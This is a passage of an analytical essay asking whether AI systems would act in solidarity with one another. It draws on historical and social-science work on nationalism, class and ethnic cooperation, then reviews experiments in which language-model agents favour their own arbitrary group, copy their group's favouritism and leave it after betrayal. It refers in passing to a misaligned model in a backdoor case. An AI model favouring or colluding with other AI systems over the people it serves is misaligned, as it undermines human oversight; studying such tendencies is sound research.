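The condition for loyalty that requires sacrifice makes this even more surprising. One soldier, like one striker, hardly changes the outcome, so even a man who cared about every stranger in the country as much as about himself would seldom have had reason to enlist for their sake. Men who enlisted either expected something in return or had a motive that the condition leaves out, such as a sense of duty that doesn't depend on results.

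Many volunteers expected something in return. The army paid them, and some had lost their jobs when the war began. Many also thought the war would be short. Women in some towns handed white feathers to men in civilian clothes to shame them as cowards. The army also formed "Pals" battalions, in which men who enlisted together from one town, factory or football club could serve side by side. Recruiters evidently believed that men would be more willing to fight for the nation alongside people they knew.

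Even then, most men did not volunteer. In the summer of 1915 the government registered the whole adult population and found about five million men of military age who were not in the forces, although perhaps a third of them worked in jobs that the country needed. Much of this reluctance surely came from having a family to support or a sensible fear of being killed. National loyalty led a very large minority to risk their lives, and the government had to conscript many of the rest.

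National solidarity is still real when a man enlists partly from shame, because his neighbours shame him for failing to do what they think he owes the nation. They probably wouldn't hand out feathers on behalf of an arbitrary category, such as people born on a Tuesday. But the nation's importance to him had been built up over generations. Its schools had taught him in one language and told him its history, and its government might protect or tax him for the rest of his life. His sacrifice is therefore poor evidence of what people will do for a category whose members share only the label.

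### The categories nobody remembers

Someone who thought of Haiti and the British volunteers would say that a category often overrides other interests, while someone who thought of the SPD and Tlaxcala would say that it rarely does. A few famous examples can't settle how often it happens, because they became famous for reasons connected with whether the category prevailed.

Historians write about groups that acted together. People who share a category but never organise leave no manifestos, treaties or battles, and eventually nobody thinks of them as a possible group. For example, teachers in nineteenth-century Europe commonly forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, but nobody asks why left-handed people failed to unite over this grievance.

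Suppose a country has 1,000 categories of people that could become groups that act together, and 20 of them do. Historians write books about 15 of those 20, and about five of the other 980 because their failure to unite was surprising. A reader of all 20 books would find that 75% of the categories they cover had become groups, although only 2% of all the categories in the country had.

History may exaggerate dramatic betrayals of the well-known categories as well as dramatic loyalty to them. Socialist parties' votes for war credits in August 1914 are famous because they defied expectations, while the many occasions on which unions sent money to strikers abroad are little remembered. The bias in which categories become well known is harder to correct, because even the everyday words "class" and "nation" exist partly as a result of people organising around them. "AI" has a similar advantage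 in discussions of AI solidarity, because it already names the subject and so is easy to imagine as the name of a side.

### Two attempts at a rate

An estimate of how often nationalism takes hold must include the cases in which it did not. In 1983, the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner compared the number of nationalisms that existed with the number that could have existed. He took language as a rough sign of a separate culture and used a linguist's estimate of about 8,000 languages, against about 200 states. Some states were not built on nationalism, and some nationalist movements had no state, but he thought these adjustments would roughly cancel out. To be generous, he multiplied the result by four, which gave 800 effective nationalisms. Even then, only one potential nationalism in ten had become real.

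Gellner compared the nationalisms that never emerged to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. The Scottish Highlands, for example, differed more in language from the rest of Scotland than Scotland did from the rest of the United Kingdom, but there was no Highland nationalism. He took this as evidence against the idea that nations already exist and only need to be awakened.

Gellner's ratio of one in ten depends heavily on what one counts. Without his generous multiplication, it is one in 40. If the world has 6,000 languages, as other estimates suggest, his 800 nationalisms make it about one in seven or eight. Counting dialects or shared histories as well would make it much lower, since Scottish nationalism itself rests more on history than on language. Leaving out languages with only a few thousand speakers would raise it, because groups that small could hardly run a modern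 state. It is safer to conclude that a shared language, which is much more than a label, usually doesn't lead people to demand their own state.

Gellner's figure also doesn't measure smaller forms of loyalty. People who speak a minority language may help each other find work, marry within the group and give money to its churches without wanting independence. Gellner's count of successes would exclude the Black American students whom White and colleagues studied, although many of them passed up money to support their group's cause.

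In 1996, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin compared the recorded cases of ethnic violence in Africa, from independence to 1979, with the number of opportunities for it. Until then, scholars had mostly studied places where violence broke out, which made violence look like a normal result of ethnic difference. Fearon and Laitin found that in an average year, only about 5 in every 10,000 pairs of neighbouring ethnic groups had a recorded violent conflict.

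At that rate, a country with 40 such pairs would have one conflict every 50 years on average. If the risk were the same for every pair in every year, any given pair would have about a 1% chance of violence over two decades. Fighting tends to recur in the same places, so the share of pairs that fought at all was probably even smaller. Nearly all of these groups lived side by side without serious violence nearly all of the time, even though many of the states were new and weak and their borders often put together groups that had not chosen to share a government.

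Members of those groups may have been loyal to each other even where the groups did not fight. Two groups may stay at peace because each is organised well enough to punish its own troublemakers before the other side retaliates, and Fearon and Laitin thought this was one of the ways in which peace survived. The records may also have missed small incidents. Counting conflicts also gives each one the same weight, although the damage varies enormously. An observer who had looked only at how seldom ethnic groups fight would have been badly unprepared for Rwanda in 1994, where organisers of a genocide against the Tutsi killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

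Premise 2 needs the share of occasions on which people who have only a label in common support each other even though their interests conflict. Neither figure measures exactly that, and it isn't clear how anyone could count those occasions, since people belong to countless categories and pass up chances to act on them every day. Languages and ethnic groups are still a useful comparison, because their members usually share customs, relatives and places as well as a name. If nine out of ten languages never produce a national movement, a category whose members share only a name should be much less likely to produce one, unless something else ties their fates together, as slavery did in Saint-Domingue.

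## What turns a category into a group that acts together

How much the members of a category have in common seems to be a poor guide to whether they will act together. Scottish Highlanders shared a language and a homeland but never demanded their own state. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue overthrew their owners and founded a state, even though many of them could not understand each other's first languages.

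### Sharing a situation is not enough

Karl Marx, in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), described how English factory workers came to act together. Industry had given them a common situation and interests, which made them a class in relation to their employers, but not yet a class "for itself". People usually call the earlier stage a "class in itself", although Marx never used that phrase, according to the German reference entry *Klasse an sich / für sich*.

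A factory brings together strangers who compete for work. But they all want to stop their wages from falling, so they form a union. Employers then unite too, and the workers come to care more about preserving the union than about their wages. Marx wrote that this amazed English economists, who saw workers give up a good part of their pay to support associations that were supposed to raise it. If he was right, the workers' alliance had become something closer to solidarity.

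Five years later, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, Marx described a class that had not made this change. Millions of French peasants lived in almost identical conditions, but each family worked its own plot, produced most of what it ate and had few dealings with other families. Poverty and bad roads kept them apart. Marx compared them to potatoes in a sack. He thought they looked to a strong ruler for protection because they couldn't defend their own interests.

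In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker warns against assuming that people who share a category are already a group. He calls it "groupism" to treat ethnic groups, nations and races as if each were a single actor with its own interests. By a group, he means people who interact, recognise each other as members, feel some solidarity and can act together. A category is at best a starting point for such a group. Brubaker prefers the term "groupness" for something that rises and falls, and he expects it to fade as everyday concerns return unless something sustains it.

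When people say that the Kurds or the Kosovo Albanians did something, the actor is usually an organisation with money and staff, such as a party, a militia or a church. Its leaders may make their living from the category and want things that the category's other members don't.

Leaders can also create the unity they claim to represent. In 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), then small and badly equipped, stepped up its attacks on Serbian police. Brubaker describes this as a deliberate attempt to provoke reprisals, which fell mostly on civilians. Afterwards both Albanians and Serbs in Kosovo identified more strongly with their own side, and the KLA gained recruits and money. The strategy worked partly because earlier conflict had divided the two communities. In the Romanian city of Cluj, by contrast, politicians quarrelled bitterly over the status of the Hungarian minority throughout the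 1990s, but Brubaker found that groupness among residents was generally low.

### Which categories are useful to politicians

A border in southern Africa helps show why leaders choose some categories over others. Colonial powers drew the border between what are now Zambia and Malawi without regard to the people who lived there, so Chewas and Tumbukas live on both sides. Daniel Posner (2004) used this as a natural experiment in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*. He interviewed fewer than 200 people in four villages near the border, one Chewa and one Tumbuka in each country.

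People on both sides of the border described the same cultural differences. The two groups speak different languages and have different dances, for example, and Tumbuka families expect a much larger payment when a daughter marries. But these differences mattered far more in Malawi. About 60% of villagers there said they would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group, compared with about 20% in Zambia. More than half would not marry someone from the other group, compared with about a quarter in Zambia.

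Posner attributes the contrast to the groups' share of each country's population. Chewas made up more than half of Malawi's population by his count, and Tumbukas a little over a tenth, so a politician could build a party around either. In Zambia, Chewas were about 7% of the population and Tumbukas about 4%. Neither group was large enough to be much help to a candidate in a national election, so politicians appealed to both as "Easterners" and set them against people from other regions.

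The two countries' histories are the obvious alternative explanation. Malawi's first president, Hastings Banda, favoured Chewas and made their language the national one, and Tumbukas had good reason to resent it. But group size may help explain this history too, since a Zambian president would have gained little by favouring 7% of the population. A comparison of four villages can't rule out every other difference between the countries as a cause.

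Posner later found a similar change within Zambia (*Institutions and Ethnic Politics in Africa*, 2005). While the country had only one legal party, elections were mainly contests between local candidates, and voters paid most attention to tribe. Once several parties competed for national power, voters paid more attention to the larger language groups. They already had both identities, so they did not have to acquire a new one. According to MIT News, Posner had noticed in 1993 that Zambians complained about Bemba-speakers controlling the government, while those Bemba-speakers described themselves as members of smaller tribes such as the Bisa or the Mambwe.

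Posner argues that people prefer the category that puts them in a coalition large enough to win but no larger than necessary. Suppose the winners of an election in a country of one million people share $100 million. If their coalition includes 55% of the population, each member gets about $182. If it includes 80%, each gets $125. A very broad category may therefore lose its appeal because it excludes so few people.

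### Why members don't contribute

Even if a category is the right size, its members may prefer to let others do the work, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins something that all its members enjoy, such as a higher price for their crops, the members who did nothing, whom economists call free riders, benefit as much as those who paid for the campaign.

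If a contribution costs one member c and is worth V to the whole group of n members, a self-interested member will make it only if:

V ÷ n > c

Suppose a grain farmer can spend $500 on lobbying that will raise growers' incomes by $10,000 in total. If there are ten growers, the farmer's share is $1,000, so the lobbying is worth it, but if there are 10,000, the share is $1. Nobody will pay for the lobbying then, even if the growers agree completely about what they want.

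Caring about the other growers could change this, but people seldom care as much about each member of a large category as they do about a single partner in a game.

Olson concluded that large groups need *selective incentives*, meaning rewards only for contributors or punishments only for non-contributors. American doctors, for example, joined their professional association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice claims, and the association could use their fees for lobbying. Many unions relied on agreements that made membership a condition of the job. Small groups can use social pressure instead, so a large organisation often does better if it is made up of many small branches.

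Olson's argument is also an objection to Marx, who reasoned that workers would act together because they had common interests. Critics had often accused Marx of exaggerating how self-interested people are. Olson replied that if workers really were self-interested, most of them would leave the class struggle to others.

Olson's theory explains inaction better than it explains action. Millions of people vote, demonstrate and give to campaigns although nobody rewards them for it. Punishment raises the same problem, because somebody has to take the trouble to punish and everyone else benefits without doing so.

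### Finding and punishing defectors

Researchers had found in many countries that ethnically mixed communities provide fewer public goods, such as clean drains and local security, than communities where most people belong to one ethnic group. Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007), in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision*, tried to find out why. They recruited 300 randomly chosen people from a poor and very diverse part of Kampala, Uganda, and had them play games with members of their own and other ethnic groups.

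"Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?" sorts the possible explanations into three families. *Preference* explanations concern what people want. Members of an ethnic group may want the same public goods, or may care more about each other. *Technology* explanations concern what people can do. Members of a group may find it easier to communicate with each other or to track down someone who cheats. *Strategy selection* explanations concern what people expect of each other. They may be equally able to cooperate with anyone, but follow a norm of cooperating only with their own group.

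| Possible advantage of a shared ethnic group | How the researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Members want the same public goods | Survey about drainage, rubbish collection and security | No systematic differences between ethnic groups |
| Members care more about each other | Dividing money anonymously | No more for their own group |
| Members work together better | Solving a puzzle by talking over a partition | 48% of same-group pairs succeeded and 38% of mixed pairs, which could be chance |
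| Members can find each other | Searching for a stranger | 43% found someone from their own group, 28% someone from another |
| Members expect cooperation from each other | Dividing money when recipients could see who was giving | Selfish participants gave more to their own group |

In the two most informative games, each participant saw photographs of two other people on a screen and decided how to split 1,000 shillings, about a day's income, with them. On average, participants kept about 540 shillings and gave 230 to each of the others. When the recipients could not see who was giving, the researchers detected no effect of ethnicity on how participants split the money.

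In other rounds, everyone also saw a photograph of the giver. Most people still treated the two recipients alike, but the roughly 40% classed as egoists, because they had always made the most selfish choice in another game, gave between 23 and 52 shillings more to members of their own group. In the condition for costly loyalty, αG + r > c, visibility changes r but should not change α. Shared ethnicity in Kampala therefore seems to have affected what selfish people expected to happen to them rather than how much anyone cared.

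This differs from Chen and Li's experiment in Michigan, where students gave more weight to gains for members of their own group, although they could expect little in return. The participants in Kampala may have been too committed to equal treatment for a small preference to show. The researchers tried to allow for this with a version using two large coins, which forced people to treat the three players unequally. They still found no ethnic bias among anonymous givers.

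The researchers gave each of 148 participants a stranger's photograph, name and neighbourhood, and offered them 20,000 shillings, more than half a month's average income, for finding the person within three hours. The search matters because people who are easier to find are easier to punish. Searchers had a fairly large advantage when the target shared their ethnic group, but the evidence for this is only moderately strong because just 51 of them had such a target.

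Participants also played a prisoner's dilemma, and were 18 percentage points more likely to cooperate with someone they probably saw as a member of their own group. In some rounds a third player, the enforcer, could pay 500 shillings to take away another player's earnings. Enforcers who were not egoists punished 58% of defectors when all three players came from the same group, and 35% otherwise. This partly answers Olson's problem, since some people will pay to punish a group member who doesn't cooperate.

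With the threat of punishment, cooperation rose from 56% to 62% overall, and the advantage of a shared ethnic group disappeared. Habyarimana and colleagues had expected the threat to increase cooperation most within ethnic groups. Perhaps ethnicity matters mainly when nobody else is there to enforce cooperation. The researchers also admit that people may cooperate within their group simply because they expect others to, not because they fear punishment.

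All of this depends on people knowing who belongs, because a group can't hold its members to a norm if they can't tell each other from outsiders. But when participants later guessed strangers' ethnic groups from photographs, and were paid for correct answers, they were right only about half the time.

### Linked fate

Members need less persuading if they think helping the group helps them. The political scientist Michael Dawson used this idea in *Behind the Mule* (1994) to explain why middle-class Black Americans had stayed so loyal to the Democratic Party. Many white immigrant families had become more conservative as they grew richer, but prosperous Black families mostly had not.

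Dawson argued that race had affected the lives of Black Americans so strongly that each could use the group's interests as a quick estimate of their own. He called this the "Black utility heuristic". A Black lawyer who can't study every proposed law can ask whether each one would be good for Black people, and will usually get the right answer for herself too. On this account, linked fate does not require sacrifice, and it would weaken if discrimination declined enough for the lawyer's income to become a better guide to her interests than her race.

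Researchers measure linked fate by asking people whether what happens to Black people in the country "will have something to do with what happens in your life", and if so, how much. Gay, Hochschild and White (2016), in *Americans' Belief in Linked Fate*, report that between 60% and 83% of Black respondents in seven surveys from 1984 to 2008 saw some connection. Few researchers had asked non-Black respondents about linked fate.

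They therefore asked a national sample the question in 2009, changing the wording to match each person's race or ethnicity. 77% of Black respondents perceived a link, but so did 73% of white respondents and 67% of Asian Americans. Only 45% of Hispanic respondents did. Links with people of the same social class were about as common as links with people of the same race, and often more common.

The answers also had little relation to politics. Gay and colleagues tested 96 relationships between linked fate and political views or activities, and found nine that were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about five. The best predictor of whether people felt linked to one category was whether they felt linked to another. In a separate national survey in 2012, 87% of the Black respondents who reported linked fate with Black people also reported it with "other people in this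 country".

These results may mean that linked fate no longer sets Black Americans apart, or that the question doesn't measure linked fate. I think the second is more likely, because people readily agree with almost any version of the question. *Partisan Linked Fate in the American Mass Public* reports that over 75% of Americans also feel linked to supporters of their own party. The question's vagueness may be part of the problem. *Unbundling Linked Fate*, based on a survey of 4,435 Californians, separates the belief that harm to the group harms oneself from the belief that its progress helps oneself.

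Dawson's explanation may still be right, but the survey question is weak evidence for it. Even students who scored high on linked fate gave less to Obama's campaign when White, Laird and Allen paid them to defect.

### A better offer

People who share a fate may still refuse to act together if someone offers them something better. In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), the sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois asked why Black and white workers in the American South, whose interests he thought were practically identical, had not united after slavery ended.

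White workers earned little, but they received what Du Bois called "a sort of public and psychological wage". People treated them with courtesy because they were white. They could use the public parks and the best schools. The police came from their ranks, and the courts, which depended on their votes, treated them leniently. Meanwhile, employers could hold down everyone's pay by threatening to replace workers of one race with workers of the other.

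Black and white workers could both have had higher wages, but white workers' higher status depended on Black workers having a lower one. Suppose a white worker valued that status at 20 cents a day and expected to lose it by joining a union with Black workers. If the union had an even chance of raising his pay by 30 cents a day, his expected gain would be 15 cents, so he would be better off refusing to join.

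Some of the benefits Du Bois listed, such as better schools, were material, and white unions that excluded Black workers were also protecting their members' jobs. This makes it hard to say how much the feeling of status mattered by itself.

Workers did not always accept the offer, either. In New Orleans in 1892, employers facing a strike by three unions were willing to settle with the two mostly white unions but not with the mostly Black teamsters. The two unions refused to settle without the teamsters. More than 20,000 workers joined a general strike, and the three unions won shorter hours and overtime pay. But after a depression made work scarce, white dockworkers in the city attacked Black dockworkers in 1894 and 1895. Whether the same men acted as workers or as white men could depend on whether they expected to win together or were competing for jobs.

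### Six conditions

These cases suggest six conditions that make it more likely that people in a category will act together.

| Condition | Why it helps | Where people had it | Where people lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders treat all members alike | Members can't escape the common problem one by one | Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue | Jamaica's Maroons, who got their own treaty |
| Members can communicate | They can discover common interests and make plans | Marx's factory workers | Marx's French peasants |
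| Members can recognise each other | They know whom to help and from whom to expect help | Kampala participants who could see each other | People born on a Tuesday |
| Members can punish defectors | Free riding becomes less attractive | Students whose choices the newspaper would print | Students with no such threat |
| Leaders gain from the category | Somebody has a reason to organise it | Chewa politicians in Malawi | Chewa politicians in Zambia |
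| No better coalition is on offer | Members have less reason to leave | Saint-Domingue once France threatened to restore slavery | White workers in the American South |

Nobody has tested these conditions together on a fair sample of categories, so the number a category meets shouldn't be treated as a probability that it will act together. A serious failure on one condition can outweigh success on several others. The socialist parties of 1914 could communicate and recognise each other, and their leaders had built careers on the category of class. But no party could punish another, and each nation offered its own workers a rival coalition. The Tlaxcalans who joined Cortés also had an alternative that offered them more than unity with the Mexica.

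Strength in one condition can also partly make up for weakness in another. A government that treats every member of a category as an enemy may unite people who have few leaders and poor communication. A union that can effectively punish strike-breakers needs less goodwill among its members.

AI systems may meet some of these conditions more easily than people do, but meeting them would not make a group loyal. Five of the six mainly affect what members know, what they can gain and what they have to fear. Only being treated alike by outsiders seems likely to make members care more about each other, and that may work mostly by giving them the same interests.

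## Arbitrary group labels in language model experiments

Premise 3 requires that whatever leads people to favour those who share an arbitrary group label also operates in AI systems. The explanation based on norms is the easiest to extend to language models, because they are trained on a great deal of text about how members of groups behave.

Models are easier to study than people in one respect. An experimenter can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, changing a single sentence, and the model has no memory of the earlier trials. But a model's training data probably includes accounts of Tajfel's experiments, which were unfamiliar to the boys he tested in Bristol.

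### "We are" and "They are"

For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". They collected 1,000 of each from every model and used another program to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They gave 56 of the models only the opening phrase to continue. All but four of these were more positive about "we", and all but six were more negative about "they".

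Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are" than after "We are". For example, if 40% of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 56% of the "We are" sentences would be. Human-written web text showed the same pattern, with odds 68% and 70% higher.

Hu and colleagues also trained several older models further on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The gap in positive sentences grew from 86% to 361%, and the gap in negative ones from 83% to 550%. When they removed the posts' positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" before training, a small model called GPT-2 ended up with almost no gap in positive sentences. This is good evidence that models can learn to praise "us" from text, and premise 3 most plausibly depends on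 this kind of learning.

It is weaker evidence that models favour a group of their own. A model can learn how people write about their own groups without counting itself as a member of any. For example, GPT-2 produced a sentence beginning "We are a group of talented young people", which does not describe GPT-2. These models also had nothing to give to or withhold from any group.

The models are also old, ranging from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4, released in 2023. Hu and colleagues found that training on human preferences, which developers of commercial chatbots use heavily, tended to reduce both gaps. But in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) still found differences between "we" and "they" sentences across ten Chinese models. Training to follow instructions often narrowed the gap in positivity, but the gap in toxic language was more persistent.

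### Telling a model which group it belongs to

Part of *LLMs Trust Their Own* is a closer equivalent of the Bristol experiments because it used meaningless groups. Researchers told 12 models that they were in Group Blue and showed them a question that seven other participants had all answered wrongly. Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose slightly to 16.4% when the other seven were also in Group Blue, and fell to 4.2% when they were in Group Green.

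The label therefore mainly led models to discount outsiders. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers told the models to reason before answering. The models then adopted the wrong answer 6.7% of the time without group labels, 8.0% when it came from Group Blue and 4.8% when it came from Group Green. Similarly, Maeda and Hashimoto's human participants showed clear favouritism only when they decided by intuition.

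Other experiments define groups by similarity. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed personas and found that the agents accepted wrong answers more often from peers whose personas resembled their own. This bias grew with similarity and shrank when the persona descriptions were removed. But a shared occupation or interest is more than a label, so the experiment has the same weakness as Tajfel's groups based on taste in paintings.

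### Kappas and Tilons

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, simulated repeated interactions between agents, which a single question can't capture. Each simulated society had 20 agents, ten labelled "Kappa" and ten labelled "Tilon". On each of 500 turns, the program paired one agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment its partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, gossip or criticise. Friendly actions raised the two agents' trust in each other, and each agent saw its own trust scores whenever it acted. Lee ran the simulation with six open models, all small by current standards, and repeated each version 20 times.

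With all six models, agents treated their own group better when they could see their partners' labels and treated both groups alike when they could not. Lee puts the difference at 5 to 16 percentage points per turn, though it was larger for some individual actions. Agents running on Qwen3, the most biased model, responded neutrally to outsiders about 30 percentage points more often than to insiders.

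In an example Lee gives, a Kappa agent met a Tilon agent and then another Kappa agent on consecutive turns. Its trust score for each was 0.50, but it introduced itself politely to the Tilon agent and complimented the Kappa agent.

By the end, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation's rules helped produce this gap, because a compliment raised both parties' trust scores, which agents could use in later decisions. Lee calculates that each percentage point of unequal treatment adds about 0.012 to the gap over 500 turns, so five points would add about 0.06.

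No model criticised or gossiped more when the labels were visible. The agents mostly withheld friendliness from outsiders. Someone counting the agents' compliments and criticisms would therefore miss the bias unless they also checked who received them.

Lee concludes that models have learned the dynamics of group identity from human text, and that the resulting bias is latent before any interaction and becomes active as soon as group membership is visible.

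Two variations help to test that view. In the main version, the labels also appeared beside every agent's name in the list of trust scores, so an agent could see how its trust differed between the groups. In the first variation, Lee removed the labels from the list and showed each agent only its own label and its current partner's. Between 34% and 80% of the bias remained, depending on the model, which suggests that much of it came from the labels rather than from seeing a pattern in the scores.

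In the other variation, agents could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their own turns. The average bias was lower in all six models, although psychologists might expect scarcity to make groups more hostile. However, compliments remained unlimited, and an agent could never keep anything for itself.

### When the agent can keep the points

The misaligned model in the backdoor case has something to lose by helping. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found no published minimal-group study of language models in which the giver lost something by giving. Chen ran the same experiment with and without such a loss, on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

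Eight agents formed two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent received a log of what it had given and received, and of how its partners had divided their other points. Chen then gave the agents a series of separate decisions, with or without the log, and with the group labels visible or hidden.

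In the *costless* task, the agent divided ten points between an insider and an outsider, and the prompt stated that it would receive nothing either way. In the *costly* task, it could also keep some or all of the points. Chen measures favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's, so an 8–2 split scores 6. Two subtractions then separate the influences:

- *Label effect* = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither
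- *History effect* = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels but no history

The label effect is the favouritism an agent shows based on a group label alone, and the history effect is the additional favouritism it shows after observing how the groups have behaved. The table lists both effects for some of the models.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
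|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When GPT-4.1 mini could not keep points for itself, it gave an insider about 8 points and an outsider about 2, knowing only their labels. When it could keep points, this difference, the label effect, fell from about 6 to about 2. Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 when they could not keep points, and their median fell from about 6 to about 2 when they could. The history effect was between about 3.5 and 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models when they could keep points. It was small for most of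 them when they could not, largely because they already gave nearly all the points to insiders based on the label, which left little room for history to change the split.

The result depended on the prompt's wording even when the agent had no points of its own at stake. When Chen deleted only the statement that the agent would receive nothing either way, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's decisions that gave one recipient all ten points fell from more than half to a quarter. Once the agent could keep points, it never gave all ten to one recipient.

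Some of the shift from label to history occurs because agents with a history give away more points, and an agent can favour insiders only with the points it gives away. On all but two of the OpenAI models, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, while agents with one kept fewer than three. For example, an agent that always gives insiders three quarters of what it gives away would split four points into three for the insider and one for the outsider, a favouritism of 2. If it gave away all ten, its favouritism would be 5. A history could therefore add three points of favouritism just by making the agent more generous.

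It is also debatable how much a model gives up in the costly task. A student in Michigan could spend the money she kept, but a model has no use for points after the experiment ends. The task shows how a model chooses when the prompt gives it an interest of its own, but not what it would do if helping another agent put the model's actual goals at risk.

### Histories that the experimenter wrote

In the ten-round games, the agents created their own history, so a model that began by favouring insiders would then see other agents doing the same. Chen prevented this feedback by writing the histories. In a *polarised* history, each group favoured itself; in an *equal* one, everyone divided the points 5–5; and in a *reversed* one, the agent's own group favoured the other group. Another history was polarised overall, but the insider in the final decision had been stingy to the agent and the outsider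 had been generous.

The figures below show favouritism in the costly task after each history. The final decision showed the candidates' names but not their groups, so the agent had to match the names to the log.

| Model | Polarised | Equal | Reversed | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
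| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 | −5.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism nearly disappeared after an equal history, and every model favoured the *other* group after a reversed one. Greater generosity can't explain this reversal, because it can make an existing preference look larger but can't reverse it. A fixed loyalty to one's own group wouldn't produce it either. Chen concludes that the agents conform to whatever they have seen their group do.

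An individual's record could override the group's. Given a stingy insider and a generous outsider, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. The label still had some influence on the models in between. When Chen showed the labels in the final decision, GPT-4.1 went from favouring the generous outsider by 1.6 points to favouring the stingy insider by about half a point.

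The newest models in the experiment, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no label effect in either task. Astra and Sonnet still showed group bias after a polarised history, when they favoured insiders by more than five points. With histories that the agents created themselves, Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions. Every Astra agent opened with an even split, so they all then saw a fair society and continued to be fair.

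Chen also tested the effect of an agent's own past decisions separately from those of others. Astra's favouritism was 0.2 when it was shown only its own part of a polarised history, and 5.0 when it was shown only the others' part. A fair model could therefore start showing favouritism after joining a population that already does, even if it would never have started the division.

Opus, by contrast, mostly didn't copy its group's favouritism towards its own members, but it did copy generosity towards the other group and repaid a generous outsider. Chen describes its conformity as asymmetric. Training may have given Opus a tendency not to favour its own group, which observing other members' behaviour only partly overcomes, but the experiment can't show where this tendency comes from.

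### A latent bias or copied behaviour

Chen's and Lee's explanations differ on whether an agent with no history should show group bias. If models have a latent group bias, a label should be enough to trigger it. If they copy what they observe, the agent should show no bias, because it has nothing to copy.

In one of Chen's tests, agents that had played ten rounds often kept favouring insiders when the final decision hid everyone's group. This could reflect either a lasting attachment or recognition of the candidates' names, so Chen gave the same two candidates new names and left the log unchanged. With the labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. With the labels visible, the new names made no difference on 11 of the 15 models and only a small difference on the rest.

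So the agents showed favouritism only when they had either a familiar name or a label to go on. With a label, they also favoured strangers who had never appeared in the game. Both this effect and the history effect grew as the agents played more rounds.

Chen presents the renaming test partly as an answer to Lee, but the test applies only loosely to Lee's results. Lee's agents showed no favouritism when the labels were hidden, so there was no leftover bias to explain. Lee called the bias invisible because it didn't show in a count of actions by type.

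The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Lee's agents gave up nothing by giving compliments, and Chen found that labels have their largest effect on decisions that require no sacrifice. Lee's agents also accumulated a shared history that could have strengthened the bias. But Chen's explanation is incomplete, because most of the models still showed a label effect of about two points in the task that required a sacrifice, when they had no history to copy. They must already have had that tendency, perhaps as a norm about how group members behave that they had learned from human text.

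The best reading is that most of these models already have a small tendency, as Lee argues, and that observed behaviour can greatly strengthen or reverse it, as Chen argues. Three of the strongest models tested lack this tendency, so learning from human writing does not always produce it. Lee's six models, which Chen did not test, may have a stronger tendency than the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

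### Betrayal and the chance to leave

Loyalty that is more than copied behaviour should survive some bad treatment. After the ten rounds, Chen wrote a continuation in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along. On all 15 OpenAI models, agents that had said they identified with their group now said they identified more with the other one. On 12 of them, the agents also gave much less to members who had taken no part. They mostly kept the points for themselves and did not give more to outsiders.

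Chen then created a neutral third group and let agents give up three of their ten points to join another group. Almost none did so without persecution. After their own group persecuted them, at least 92% of agents left with 14 of the 15 models.

Persecution by the *other* group is a better test of solidarity, because the agent's own group has done nothing wrong. Many agents still left their group. On GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra, every agent paid to leave, although none had told Chen, when asked, that it wanted to. Most of the agents that left joined the neutral group, where they would presumably be safer.

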